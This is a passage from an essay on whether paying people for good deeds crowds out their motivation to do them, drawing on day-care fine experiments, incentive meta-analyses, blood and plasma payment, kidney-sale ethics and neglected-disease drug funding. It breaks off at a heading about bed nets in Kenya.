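The second explanation fits the last four weeks better. Parents who had learned that the owner was mild still knew it after she dropped the fine. If the parents had been thinking in terms of favours and purchases, we would expect them to show restraint again once the extra care was free. To explain why they didn't, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another rule, "Once a commodity, always a commodity." They also mention the simpler possibility that lateness can persist because, once several parents are late on the same day, the teacher has to stay anyway and one more does little harm.

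So the standard example of crowding out may have another explanation, though it still shows that a small penalty can increase the behaviour it is meant to discourage.

Some economists doubted even that. The blog post *Revenge of the Game Theorist* quotes the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, who found the result hard to believe and thought behavioural economists were too quick to accept "sexy" findings. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment with some changes Rubinstein had suggested, such as having the managers agree that he could phone them to ask about it. The study again covered ten centres, six of them with a 10-shekel fine, and lasted 18 weeks. Lateness rose when the fine began and rose further after it ended. This time the researchers also had records for each family. Lateness increased most among the families who had been late most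 often at the start, so the fine seems to have affected them more than it affected punctual families.

In *Is a Fine Still a Price* (2020), however, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues found very little sign that fines weakened people's social or moral reasons for complying. They turned the day-care study into an online survey, describing the situation to people and asking how they would behave. People said they would be late less often if there were a fine, and they expected others to do the same. When the fine was removed, their answers returned to where they had started. A second survey, about declaring income for tax, gave similar results.

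The survey differs from the Haifa study in method as well as result. People who imagine a fine may think of it as a punishment, as the word implies, and only realise it is a bargain when they are stuck at work close to pickup time. Graf and colleagues point out that survey answers about incentives often differ from observed behaviour. The survey gives some reason to doubt that the Haifa result is general, but little reason to doubt that it happened.

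*Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment that suggests how both results could be right. The researchers paid people in advance for a tedious task. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money, but a partner then had to do extra work. Some participants faced no penalty, some had to pay the partner a small sum, and some a sum in proportion to the extra work. Average performance was the same in all three groups. But when the researchers separated participants by how much they generally cared about other people, the penalty made the considerate ones break the agreement more often and the selfish ones less often, and the two effects cancelled out.

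In a final version, the penalty went to the experimenter, so nobody could see it as compensation for the partner. The considerate participants then kept the agreement more often. This is better evidence for "a fine is a price" than the Haifa results, because the experiment directly changed what the payment meant. If the result carries over to day care, a centre might do better to send its fines to someone else.

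*Fee vs Fine*, another experiment, found the same mixed response. Faced with a penalty for taking money, some people started taking it and others stopped. Calling the penalty a fee rather than a fine led more people to stop, the opposite of what one would expect from the Haifa story.

A large enough fine can deter even people who want to be late. Gneezy and Rustichini acknowledge this, and note that many American day-care centres charge much higher fines and have few late parents. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001) found in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection* that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine went up.

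### Why the reviews disagree

Ten day-care centres are a small sample. Reviews that combine many experiments draw on more evidence, but they seem to contradict one another.

Deci and colleagues (1999), in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, combined 128 studies and found that rewards damage interest. Rewards for doing a task at all lowered people's later willingness to do it in their free time by 0.40 of a standard deviation, a unit based on how much people normally differ from one another. Rewards for finishing the task lowered this by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. When the researchers asked people how interesting they found the task, the effect was less than half as large for the first two kinds of reward. Praise raised free-time activity by 0.33. Money and prizes tended to do more harm to children than to students.

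Cerasoli and colleagues (2014), in *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, looked instead at performance at school, at work and in physical activities, using 183 samples with more than 212,000 people. People with more intrinsic motivation performed better, whether or not there was an incentive. The link was weaker when pay depended directly on performance, which is consistent with crowding out. Intrinsic motivation better predicted the quality of what people did, while incentives better predicted the quantity. Another review, Garbers and Konradt's *The effect of financial incentives on performance* (2014), found that paying individuals for performance improved it by about 0.32 of a standard deviation.

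Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) reached a less encouraging conclusion in *Financial Incentives and Performance*. They collected 1,568 estimates from 44 economics papers, on outcomes that included school grades, work, games and gifts to charity. They expressed each estimate as a partial correlation, which measures how closely performance follows pay after allowing for other factors, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no connection. The average was only 0.046.

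Even that average was probably too high, because researchers may not publish a puzzling result or may try a different analysis, and journals may prefer clear findings. Small, imprecise studies report larger effects than big, precise ones, which is a sign of this selection, since a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. Cala and colleagues estimate that a clearly positive result was almost three times as likely to be published as an inconclusive one. After correcting for this in several ways, they put the average at around 0.02. It was somewhat higher in laboratory experiments, at 0.07, and slightly lower for grades and charity than for games and work.

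| Review | What it measures | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deci and colleagues | Interest in a task, including whether people choose to do it in their free time | 128 studies | Rewards lower free-time activity by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations |
| Cerasoli and colleagues | Performance | 183 samples | Intrinsic motivation helps with or without incentives |
| Garbers and Konradt | Performance | 116 studies of individual pay | Pay raises performance by 0.32 standard deviations |
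| Cala and colleagues | Performance, including gifts to charity | 1,568 estimates from 44 economics papers | Close to zero after correcting for publication bias |

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because the reviews measure different things. A child who gets a prize for each drawing may draw more this week and less next month. Deci and colleagues would count the later drop as a loss, while researchers reviewing performance would count the earlier rise as a gain. The conflict between the last two reviews is more serious, because both measure performance. Cala and colleagues say that none of the psychology reviews corrected for publication bias, so those reviews may overstate whichever effect researchers expected. Their own review covers only economics papers, most of which report field experiments.

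An average close to zero counts against the view that paying people reliably makes them do better. It also counts against the view that payment usually ruins good motives, since the average should then be clearly negative. Cala and colleagues note that most of the individual papers contain both positive and negative estimates. The average would be zero if a payment attracted ten people and put off ten others, or if nobody noticed the payment.

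Very little of this evidence is about the wish to help, since most of the experiments Deci and colleagues reviewed are about enjoyable tasks. The economics review's charity results are more relevant, but they make up less than a third of its estimates.

Some incentives do increase giving. In *Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving*, Clochard, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) combined 26 experimental papers on schemes that make giving cheaper, either by refunding part of the gift to the donor or by matching it. A one per cent cut in the price of giving raised total donations by about 1.75 per cent, and the response was stronger for matches than for refunds. A match doesn't make the donor look greedy, since all the extra money goes to the charity.

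### Small payments

The size of the payment seems to matter a lot. In an experiment from 2000, Gneezy and Rustichini sent pupils to collect money for charity, and those who received a small share of what they raised collected less than those who received nothing. *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior* (2024) is a larger retest, with 245 pairs of high-school pupils. Some pairs got 1 per cent of what they collected and some got 10 per cent. The researchers made it clear that they, not the charity, were paying, so pupils didn't have to worry about taking a cut of the donations. They offered other pairs public recognition instead of money and stressed how important the task was. The rest got no incentive.

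The pairs paid 1 per cent again collected less than the pairs with no incentive. The pairs who got recognition collected more than everyone else, including those paid 10 per cent. The study provides some of the best evidence for crowding out, because it repeats an earlier finding with more people, measures real donations and concerns an act that helps others.

Small payments have also worsened performance on a task unrelated to charity. Gneezy and Rustichini paid students 60 shekels to take part in an experiment and asked them to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. One group was offered nothing extra, and the other three were offered a tenth of a shekel, 1 shekel or 3 shekels for each right answer. The group offered a tenth of a shekel did worst. The students may have been willing to try hard as part of what they had agreed to do, but not for a tenth of a shekel per right answer.

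Steward, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Incentives and prosocial discomfort*, varied the payment and the donation separately. They asked 31 people whether they would accept an electric shock in return for a donation of $0 to $20 to a charity of their choice. In one part, participants were offered no pay, and in the other they could also receive up to $10 themselves. Each participant made 210 decisions.

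People accepted more shocks when the donation was larger and when the pay was higher, but the size of the donation made less difference as the pay rose. They sometimes accepted no more often for $2 than for no pay, but they did accept more often for $10. People generally turned down offers of $0 more often in the paid part than in the unpaid part, even though the offers were the same, perhaps because they had started to compare them with the paid offers. The exact pattern is uncertain because there were 31 participants, who accepted about four offers in five.

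All of this suggests that some of the damage comes from offering any money at all. If so, a larger payment can make up for it, because the damage happens only once while the attraction of the money grows with the amount. Gneezy and Rustichini called their paper on the IQ questions *Pay Enough, or Don't Pay at All*. But if people mind more as the payment gets bigger, raising it may not help. Among the pupils who collected for charity, even those paid 10 per cent did worse than those who got only recognition.

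### Good deeds that were never a clean signal

If payment puts people off because it hides their generosity, it should do less harm when their generosity was already hard to see. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2025) make this argument about vaccination in a later paper, *Why Incentives Don't Crowd Out Prosocial Motivation*. Someone who gets a vaccine protects herself as well as other people, so nobody can tell how generous she is even if she isn't paid. The researchers predicted that payment would not crowd out the wish to help in such cases, and their experiment supported this.

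Research on vaccination itself is divided. Schneider and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that paying people to get vaccinated had no negative unintended consequences. *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation*, published by Huynh and colleagues in *Health Economics* in 2026, used a priming experiment, which reminds people of something before measuring how they feel or what they intend. The two findings may be compatible, since people could feel less public-spirited about a vaccine and still turn up for the next dose, which matters more to a health department.

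The argument about mixed motives applies to far more than vaccines. Most ordinary work that helps people is already done from mixed motives. Plumbers are paid to fix boilers, so the work doesn't prove that they want to help people, and a bonus for speed won't change that. But a woman who donates breast milk visibly gets nothing in return, so paying her could make her wish to help less clear.

Some programmers who write open-source software, which anyone may use for free, are volunteers, while others have a salary. Many want the software for themselves. In *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software*, Omidmand and Nosratabadi (2026) reviewed 41 studies of people who contribute to such software and to similar shared projects. If money crowds out enjoyment, enjoyment should be less closely linked to effort on projects where some people are paid, and people who are paid or want money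 should enjoy the work less. The link between money and effort should also vary more from study to study than the link between enjoyment and effort. Omidmand and Nosratabadi tested all three predictions and found no sign that money crowds out enjoyment.

They also found that enjoyment, a sense of belonging and the wish to help, taken together, were no more closely related to effort than reputation, career and money were. People with the first kind of motive tended to contribute less than they intended. This may be because a salary gives programmers time to write code, while volunteers have to find that time in the evening.

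These are correlations, so they can't show what would happen if a project began to pay. Volunteers who hated the introduction of pay may have left before anybody surveyed them. But a large and general crowding-out effect would probably have shown up to some extent in the surveys.

### People who already give

Payment can reduce giving more where people already give a lot. In *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations*, Lancker, Iyer and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,058 people in rural Senegal. Each person received real money and decided how much of it to donate to a public good, once with a private reward for donating and once without. The reward grew with the donation, but only up to a threshold.

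Suppose the threshold is 300 and a woman would give 500 without a reward. The reward gives her something back on the first 300 but does not change the cost of the next 200. If her wish to give and her wish for the reward simply add up, she should still give 500. But people who gave more than the threshold when there was no reward gave 13 per cent less, on average, when there was one. The reward seems to have reduced the warm glow they got from each further coin.

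One objection is that many people picked out for being unusually generous in one game will be less generous in another just by chance. Lancker and colleagues reply that chance would produce the same fall whichever game came first, but they found a much larger fall when the game without the reward came first. The fall was also larger among those who gave most and among wealthier and better-educated people, though this may be because such people gave more to begin with.

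*The Interactive Effect of Incentive Salience and Prosocial Motivation on Prosocial Behavior* reports a similar result from three experiments with 2,203 adults and a fundraising campaign among 22,468 former students. Advertising a charity's rewards more prominently worked better with people who had little wish to help than with people who already wanted to.

A milk bank with a loyal group of unpaid donors would therefore take a real risk by offering them a token sum. A company that opened in a town where nobody had ever donated milk would have much less to lose. Both would also need to find out where any extra help comes from. *Incentives for prosocial activities*, a review from the labour-economics institute IZA, concludes that incentives often increase good deeds at a reasonable cost, but warns that they may draw people away from other good deeds. If 15 new volunteers at a food bank have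 all left a homeless shelter, the food bank will record a gain even though the total number of volunteers hasn't changed.

### After the money stops

The worst outcome would be that people help less after the payment ends than they did before it began. The parents in Haifa are an example if their lateness came from a loss of conscience and not just from learning more about the owner.

The evidence from conservation is more reassuring. Many governments and charities pay farmers and other land users to protect forests, soil or water, and critics fear that these people will stop caring about conservation once the money runs out. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) combined experiments in which 2,894 people who live off such resources made 44,540 conservation decisions. Payment increased conservation while it lasted.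 After it ended, there was on average no sign that having been paid made people conserve less, whether conservation helped the participants themselves or other people.

Vorlaufer and colleagues have doubts about the quality of the experiments and how far they apply to real schemes. An experiment usually ends the same day, whereas a farmer may receive payments for ten years and come to rely on them. The results from Senegal are similar, though. Giving did not fall sharply among people who played first with the reward and then without it, so the effect seems largely to have ended when the reward did.

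*Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (Gächter and colleagues, 2025) reports eight employment experiments with less comforting results. In a basic experiment of this type, one participant plays an employer and offers a wage, and another plays a worker and decides how hard to work. Workers are free to do the minimum, but they often repay a generous wage with extra effort. Gächter and colleagues let some employers use contracts with explicit incentives and later took those contracts away. Workers then put in less voluntary effort than workers who had never had such a contract, even when the same pairs dealt with each other repeatedly.

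Most of the fall occurred because employers who had been able to use incentives offered lower wages, which gave workers less kindness to repay. Workers still repaid a generous wage with extra effort at much the same rate. A charity that begins to pay its volunteers could make a similar mistake by deciding it no longer has to thank them.

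## Giving and selling blood, plasma and kidneys

The worry about crowding out began with blood. In *The Gift Relationship*, Titmuss compared Britain, where blood donors were unpaid, with the United States, where many people sold their blood. In *The Gift of Blood*, an essay taken from the book, Titmuss (1971) estimated that American blood banks and drug companies bought about half of the blood and plasma they collected, and that only 7 per cent came from people simply giving to strangers. Most of the rest came from people repaying blood that they or their relatives had received, or earning credit in case their family needed some later.

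Titmuss argued that payment drives out volunteers, and that a commercial system wastes blood and so spends more on each pint it uses. *Incentivizing Blood Donation* (Niza, Tung and Marteau, 2013) points out that he did not predict a fall in the total supply, though people often remember his book for that claim. Payment could drive out volunteers and still increase the supply if it attracted more sellers than it lost volunteers.

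His figures made the American system look bad. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, the United States wasted about 30 per cent of the blood it collected and Britain about 2 per cent. Singer (1973), in *Altruism and Commerce*, cites the book's finding that the share of New York's blood coming from unpaid community donors fell from 20 per cent in 1956 to 1 per cent in 1966. In England and Wales, where no donors were paid, donations rose by 31 per cent between 1961 and 1967. A share can fall just because paid supplies have grown, but Singer adds that American blood banks relying mainly on volunteers also collected fewer units. Still, these countries differed in many ways besides payment.

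Titmuss had a stronger case on safety. No laboratory test could then detect hepatitis in blood, so patients depended on donors to be truthful about their health, and a donor who badly needs $5 has a reason to lie. Titmuss describes a study of 68 heart-surgery patients in which 53 per cent of those who got nearly all their blood from paid donors caught hepatitis, compared with none of those who got nearly all of it from volunteers. The patients in the two groups were similar, but some of the paid blood came from another part of the country, and the researchers had not yet ruled out a regional cause. Even the economist Kenneth Arrow, the book's best-known critic, agreed that payment gives donors a reason to hide an infection, according to AcaWiki's summary of his reply, *Gifts and exchanges*.

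### Whether a market takes away the chance to give

Titmuss also thought that a market in blood takes away people's freedom to give. Arrow could not see how, since people who want to give blood can still do so when others are allowed to sell it. He also asked why a market should "decrease the altruism embodied in giving blood".

Singer agrees that nobody loses the right to give, but he replies that the gift itself changes. He quotes a young British machine operator who told Titmuss that you can't get blood from supermarkets, so people have to come forward themselves. In Britain, even a millionaire depended on donors like her. Once blood is for sale, the millionaire can buy it, and her donation only saves someone the price of a pint. Sandel (2013) takes this further in *Market Reasoning as Moral Reasoning*, suggesting that a donor in a country with a blood market might wonder whether to keep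 her blood and give $50 instead, so that the blood bank can buy a pint from a homeless person who needs the income.

Arrow was wrong that a market leaves every old option in place, because it removes the option of giving something that money can't buy. It is less clear how much this matters. Supermarkets sell tinned soup, and people still give it to food banks without feeling that the gift is pointless. In *Selling Yourself*, Archard (2002) also defends Titmuss, but argues that a blood market damages people's sense of belonging to one community, rather than their freedom.

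Singer's evidence that a market reduces giving is weaker. Nearly 80 per cent of the 3,800 answers that Titmuss collected from British donors expressed a strong sense of responsibility for other people's needs. But Britain had no blood market, and most of these donors might have kept giving if one had opened. Singer concedes this, though he doubts that the machine operator would have.

Arrow and Singer also disagreed about whether altruism runs out. Arrow did not want to "use up recklessly the scarce resources of altruistic motivation", and preferred to save them for problems that prices can't solve. Singer replied that altruism may be more like sexual potency, which fades if rarely used, and Sandel compares it to a muscle. Singer cites experiments in which drivers were more likely to help a woman with a broken-down car if they had just passed a man helping another woman change a tyre. These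 experiments show that seeing someone help encourages others to do the same, but not that helping leaves the helper with more altruism for the next person, which is the point in dispute.

### Do rewards bring in more blood?

*Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (Mellström and Johannesson, 2005) tested the effect of payment in Sweden. Some people were invited to become blood donors without payment, and others were offered 50 kronor, or about $7. A third group could either keep the 50 kronor or give it to charity. Among women, the offer of money cut the number willing to become donors by almost half, and adding the charity option fully reversed the drop. Among men, the offers made no significant difference.

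The charity result fits the idea that people dislike looking greedy, because a woman who gives the money away has no reason to feel embarrassed. But Niza and colleagues note that the experiment was too small to detect modest effects, and that larger studies did not find the same difference between women and men.

The American Red Cross experiment in *Rewarding Altruism?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2011) was much bigger, with nearly 100,000 people. Some of them could get a gift card worth $5, $10 or $15 for coming to give blood. The offers made people more likely to donate, and larger gift cards worked better. People who knew about the rewards also brought others along.

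However, some donors at drives with gift cards would otherwise have given blood at a drive without them. In *Will There Be Blood?* (2012), the same economists looked at nearly 14,000 Red Cross drives and found that this switching explained a substantial part of the increase. Suppose a drive would normally attract 100 donors, and attracts 120 when it offers a $10 gift card. If 8 of the extra 20 would have given at another drive, the Red Cross has spent $1,200 on 12 more pints, or $100 a pint. The rewards also changed the timing of donations, which fell briefly after the offer ended. Even after allowing for both effects, the rewards increased donations overall.

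Some people in the experiment learned about the gift card only after they had come to give blood. Afterwards, they were less likely to donate than people who got no gift card. This looks like crowding out, since the surprise can't have affected who turned up. But the published version of the study, *Rewarding Volunteers*, reports that the incentives had no long-term effects, so any crowding out was probably limited.

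Two 2013 reviews of this kind of research reached nearly opposite conclusions. Niza and colleagues found seven randomised studies with more than 93,000 participants and were able to combine five of them. They concluded that incentives did not affect the likelihood of donating. Macis, one of the Red Cross researchers, describes the other review, which he wrote with Lacetera and Slonim, on a World Bank blog. They looked at 19 incentives offered to real donors, including T-shirts, gift cards and a paid day off work. Eighteen increased donations, and the exception was a free cholesterol test.

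Part of the explanation is that they counted different studies. Niza and colleagues accepted only published experiments that assigned people to groups at random, and their search stopped at the end of 2011. Macis and his co-authors also used records of real incentive programmes and some newer experiments. For one of the American studies, Niza and colleagues couldn't get data on the unrewarded group, so they used people who got a surprise reward as the comparison group. This was reasonable, since people who didn't know about the reward couldn't have come because of it, but it left out part of the evidence.

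The reviewers also treated uncertainty differently. If 10 per cent of people would give blood without a reward, the combined estimate from Niza and colleagues implies that about 12 per cent would give with one, with a margin of error from about 9 to 15 per cent. That range includes a small fall, no change and a rise of half, so "no impact" is too strong a summary. But we can learn little about the size of the effects by counting how many incentives had a positive effect, as Macis does.

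Finally, the two reviews tested different versions of Titmuss's claim. Niza and colleagues say he was right if rewards cost money and bring in no extra blood. Macis says the fear about payment was mistaken if rewards don't reduce donations. If a reward had no effect on donations, Niza and colleagues would therefore conclude that Titmuss was right, while Macis would conclude that his followers were wrong.

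The larger field studies make it likely that small rewards bring in some extra blood. They are weaker evidence about cash, because Macis thinks donors saw the gift cards as a thank-you rather than a payment. They also don't fully test Titmuss's fear about safety. In one study, the blood bank rejected 0.12 per cent of donations at sites that advertised rewards and 0.14 per cent at other sites, which is reassuring. But the two studies of quality in the review by Niza and colleagues covered people who had given before, not new donors who came for the money. The American rewards were also usually for turning up, even if the person couldn't then give, so donors had no need to lie about hepatitis to get the gift card.

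The United States largely took Titmuss's advice. Healy says in *Last Best Gifts* that *The Gift Relationship* prompted the country to reorganise its blood supply around volunteers, although many people still believe it depends on paid donors.

### Plasma

Drug companies use plasma, the liquid part of blood, to make medicines for immune deficiencies, bleeding disorders and other illnesses. People can give plasma far more often than whole blood because a machine separates it and returns their red cells. *The blood feud* (Jaworski, 2025) reports that paid donors supply nearly 90 per cent of the plasma used in these medicines, and that 67 per cent comes from the United States. Only the United States, Germany, Austria, Hungary and Czechia have a record of collecting enough for their own patients, and all five allow payment. Italy and Australia forbid payment but import medicines made from paid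 donors' plasma.

Jaworski, an ethicist who favours payment, argues that the main purpose of collecting plasma is to give patients medicine. He imagines two towns. One has paid firefighters who put out every fire. The other has noble volunteers who put out half, and it pays the first town to deal with the rest. Nobody would think the second town has the better fire service because its firefighters have purer motives. Jaworski declares consulting fees from the plasma company CSL Behring and help with travel from Grifols, a Spanish company that collects plasma and makes medicines from it. These ties are a reason to check his evidence, but they don't weaken the example of the towns.

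Jaworski also argues that if someone invented a perfect substitute for plasma, we would stop collecting it even though people would lose a chance to be generous, so generosity can't be a main purpose of the system. But generosity could still be a reason to prefer one way of collecting plasma when either would supply enough. Similarly, a family would stop cooking dinner if nobody needed to eat, but the chance to talk may still be a good reason to eat together rather than separately. Jaworski's better argument is that unpaid systems have not supplied enough plasma.

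The World Health Organization disagrees with him about the effects on volunteers. Its 2009 Melbourne Declaration warned that paid donation "can compromise the establishment of sustainable blood collection" from unpaid donors. Jaworski says the European Blood Alliance and the American Red Cross have issued similar warnings. If they are right, paying donors could give a country more medicines but leave it with less blood for surgery.

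So far the evidence mostly favours Jaworski:

- Czechia introduced paid plasma collection in late 2006. Between 2007 and 2010, plasma donations rose sevenfold while blood donations held steady.
- In the Czech city of Brno, researchers followed individual donors. At first, more people moved from the public blood service to the private plasma centre than the other way round, but by 2012 the flow had reversed.
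- In Germany, plasma donations rose by 12.7 per cent from 2022 to 2023, and blood donations by 2.6 per cent.
- A 2020 study of new paid plasma centres in Canada and the United States found no harm to unpaid blood donation.

Steady or rising blood donations don't prove that payment did no harm, since they might have risen more without it. The Brno study is more informative because it shows where people went.

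Canada now combines paid and unpaid plasma collection. Each province decides whether companies may pay people who give plasma, and several provinces allow it. In 2022, Canadian Blood Services, which runs the blood supply outside Quebec, agreed that Grifols could collect plasma as its "agent". That status matters most in Ontario, where the law forbids payment but makes an exception for Canadian Blood Services. A panel for Health Canada, the national regulator, had reported in 2018 that collecting large volumes of plasma from unpaid donors costs two to four times as much as collecting it from paid ones. Before signing the agreement, Canadian Blood Services asked collectors in the four European countries whether paid plasma had reduced blood donations, and they said it had not.

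Manufacturers now remove or inactivate viruses when they process plasma, so a donor's honesty matters much less to the patient's safety than it did in 1971. Blood for transfusion doesn't always get this treatment, which Jaworski gives as one reason for not paying those donors.

The donors' own health is now the bigger concern. Health Canada reviewed the deaths of two people who had given plasma in Winnipeg and found no link to their donations. That is some reassurance about those two cases, but reviewing them can't establish whether frequent donation carries a small risk. Jaworski cites a 2025 study by Haugen and colleagues in which about a quarter of people who gave plasma every week developed low levels of an important antibody. The United States allows two donations in seven days, while Czechia allows one every two weeks. Unpaid donors might also give too often, but someone who needs the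 money for rent has more reason to. Limiting how often people can donate would address this without ending payment.

### From giving a kidney to selling one

The body replaces donated blood and plasma, but not a donated kidney. A kidney donor has major surgery and then lives with one kidney. American law has banned the sale of organs since 1984. The End Kidney Deaths Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress in 2025, would give people who donate a kidney to a stranger a tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years. The credit would be refundable, so donors who owe no tax would get the money too.

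British law also bans payment for kidneys, though donors can claim back travel costs and lost earnings. Two British ethicists, Charles Erin and John Harris, have proposed a market with only one buyer, the health service, which would give the kidneys to patients according to medical need. In 2011, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics more cautiously suggested that Britain test offering to pay the funeral costs of registered organ donors who die in circumstances that allow donation.

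IEET, a technology-ethics institute, sets out the usual economic case for payment. Patients already get kidneys from the dead and from altruistic living donors, and paid donors would be an additional source. Brennan and Jaworski's book *Markets Without Limits* offers a moral argument too. They hold that if people may do something for free, they may also do it for money. Applied to kidneys, the argument goes like this:

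1. A person may give a kidney to a stranger.
2. If she may give something away, she may sell it, unless the sale adds a wrong that the gift did not involve.
3. Selling a kidney adds no such wrong, or none that good rules can't prevent.
4. So she may sell a kidney under good rules.

A judge may rule for the plaintiff but may not take money for it. She may not do it as a favour to a friend either, because she has to decide on the merits, so her case is not a counterexample to the second step. Nearly everyone agrees, however, that a person may give her kidney to whomever she likes, so the third step is the one to dispute. One objection is that a sale corrupts the kidney or the way people think about the body, and another is that it exploits the seller.

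### Corruption

As Sandel points out, a bought kidney works as well as a donated one. This makes it unlike a bought friend, who isn't really a friend. So his argument against selling kidneys can't be that money ruins the organ. Instead it is about how people should value it:

1. Parts of the human body deserve a higher kind of regard than ordinary commodities.
2. Buying and selling kidneys treats them as commodities, and encourages people to see bodies as collections of spare parts.
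3. Treating something as less than it deserves corrupts it.
4. So a market in kidneys is corrupting, which is a reason to oppose it even if it saves lives.

Sandel takes the idea of higher and lower ways of valuing things from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. She argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that we properly value some things by using them and others by respecting or loving them. Sandel's objection that selling something can degrade it is separate from any worry about poverty. He gives the example of lobbyists in Washington, who pay people to queue for seats at congressional hearings. Sandel thinks selling access to a democratic institution would be degrading even if the government gave ordinary citizens vouchers so that they could afford to do the same.

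It is doubtful that paying for something makes people respect it less. In *The Egalitarian Intuition*, a reply to Sandel in Boston Review, the philosopher Debra Satz observes that a religious person can buy a Bible without thinking that its price shows what it is worth. Jaworski says that we respect nurses who draw a salary, and that when someone is rude to a waiter we blame the customer rather than the fact that the service is paid for. A tax credit for the donor seems unlikely to make a patient who has just come off dialysis think of her new kidney as a spare part.

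Jaworski also argues that a payment to a donor need not be a price for the body part. A garage charges separately for parts and labour, and plasma companies say they pay donors for their time. If so, they should also pay someone who spends an hour at the centre but whose plasma turns out to be unusable. The American tax credit would fail a similar test if donors got nothing when surgeons had to abandon the operation halfway through. A flat $50,000 also looks more like a reward for a kidney than a wage for some weeks of tests and recovery.

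Kidney exchanges create a problem for the corruption argument. Suppose a man wants to give his wife a kidney but has the wrong blood type, and another couple have the opposite problem. Each man can give a kidney to the other's wife. The economist Alvin Roth helped to design such schemes to get around people's dislike of organ sales. Sandel says they avoid a mercenary attitude to the body, and this seems right. But each husband gives up a kidney only because he gets something very valuable for it. If that isn't corrupting, then giving a kidney in return for something can't be corrupting in itself. The difference would have to lie in money itself or in what people want the money for, and a man might want it to pay for his wife's cancer treatment.

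Sandel could reply that one respectful patient or one devoted husband proves little, because he is worried about how a whole society's attitudes change over time. He may be right, but the evidence on plasma gives little support to this prediction, since Germans and Czechs still give blood without pay. Even if he is right, the loss has to be weighed against the lives that extra kidneys would save. Sandel accepts that a practice can be degrading and still do more good than harm. Satz adds that some ways of valuing things may be crude but still shouldn't be illegal, and a free country does let people buy wedding toasts.

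### Exploitation

Satz thinks fairness may matter more. The argument from exploitation is about the people most likely to sell:

1. Payment for kidneys would mainly attract people who badly need money.
2. Someone desperate enough can't freely refuse a large sum.
3. It is wrong to take advantage of a person who can't freely refuse, even if she ends up better off.
4. So it is wrong to pay for kidneys.

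Sandel gives the example of a desperately poor peasant who sells a kidney. The peasant's poverty may in effect force him to sell, in which case his agreement means little. Titmuss had a related complaint about the American blood trade as a whole, which he thought moved blood from the poor to the rich.

The usual reply is that a ban doesn't make anyone less poor. If selling a kidney is the best of a man's bad options, a ban leaves him only worse ones. Jaworski makes this point about plasma donors, who get about 20 to 30 per cent of a price of around $200 a litre. That may be too little, but under a ban they would get nothing. He adds that a country can't consistently call paying donors exploitation while importing medicines made from paid donors' plasma. It could stop importing them, but its patients would suffer.

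This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban payment and do nothing else for the poor. But it assumes, like Arrow's argument about blood, that an extra option can't make people worse off, and sometimes it can. Once a debtor can sell a kidney for $50,000, a moneylender can ask why he hasn't, so the debtor may have been safer when he had nothing to sell. A seller may also be so eager for the cash that he ignores what the operation could do to him in thirty years.

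Changing the amount doesn't solve both problems, because a small payment looks like a bad deal for someone giving up an organ, and a large one makes it harder for him to think clearly about the risk. The design of the scheme can help more. A tax credit spread over five years is of little use to a man who will lose his flat on Friday, so he has less reason to rush into surgery. A moneylender would also find it hard to collect the credit quickly. Doctors can turn away people whose health makes the operation too risky, and can require a waiting period. If the health system distributes the kidneys by medical need, both poor and rich patients can get them, which answers much of Titmuss's complaint.

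$50,000 would still mean more to a cleaner than to a surgeon, so more cleaners would probably apply to sell a kidney. Fishing, mining and other dangerous jobs also appeal more to people who need the money, and most people think the answer is to make the work safer and better paid. A kidney seller faces one medically supervised operation rather than years of dangerous work. This seems enough to show that a careful scheme need not be exploitative, though a cash market with private buyers and no screening very likely would be.

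It is hard to say how many extra kidneys such a scheme would produce. People who will give a pint of blood for a $10 gift card may not give a kidney for $50,000, and the evidence on plasma concerns a donation that people can repeat the next week. Relatives who would have donated might also wait if they think a paid stranger will soon provide a kidney. The American bill rewards only gifts to strangers, so it would offer relatives no reward for going ahead.

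## Good acts that bring no profit

A scheme that pays people for plasma or kidneys works only if somebody has the money to pay them. Many other good acts earn nothing because the people they help have no money, can't be charged for the help, or can't take part in a market at all.

### People who cannot pay

Suppose a dose of medicine costs $10 to make. A well-off buyer with a mild ache would pay $20 for it. A poor patient who will die without it offers $2, which is all she has. The seller would gain $10 on the first sale and lose $8 on the second, so if he cares only about profit, he sells to the well-off buyer and turns the dying patient away.

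Research costs add to the problem. Once a company has developed a drug for rich patients, another dose may cost only $1 to make. The company can then profit from selling to poor patients at $2, provided nobody resells the cheap doses to rich patients. But if only poor people catch the disease, there are no rich patients to pay for the research.

Sleeping sickness is a disease of this kind. Tsetse flies spread it, and it almost always kills people who get no treatment. According to *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers* (Anderson, 2026), doctors in the late 1990s still relied on an arsenic-based drug that killed about one patient in 20. They had once had a less dangerous drug, eflornithine, but its maker stopped producing it in 1995 because it was unprofitable. A few years later, eflornithine was sold to well-off buyers as a cream that slows the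 growth of women's facial hair.

Patients can now take a single dose of tablets instead. The Democratic Republic of the Congo registered the new drug, acoziborole, in June 2026. The drug company Sanofi developed it with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), one of about a dozen non-profit partnerships that develop medicines with no commercial appeal. DNDi says that tropical diseases of the poor very rarely attract private research money unless a partnership like DNDi starts the work. It has an interest in saying so, but the funding figures are consistent with its claim. *Smart Decisions* (Impact Global Health, 2025) reports that governments supplied 63 per cent of the money for research on neglected diseases in 2023, a record low.

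### Bed nets in Kenya

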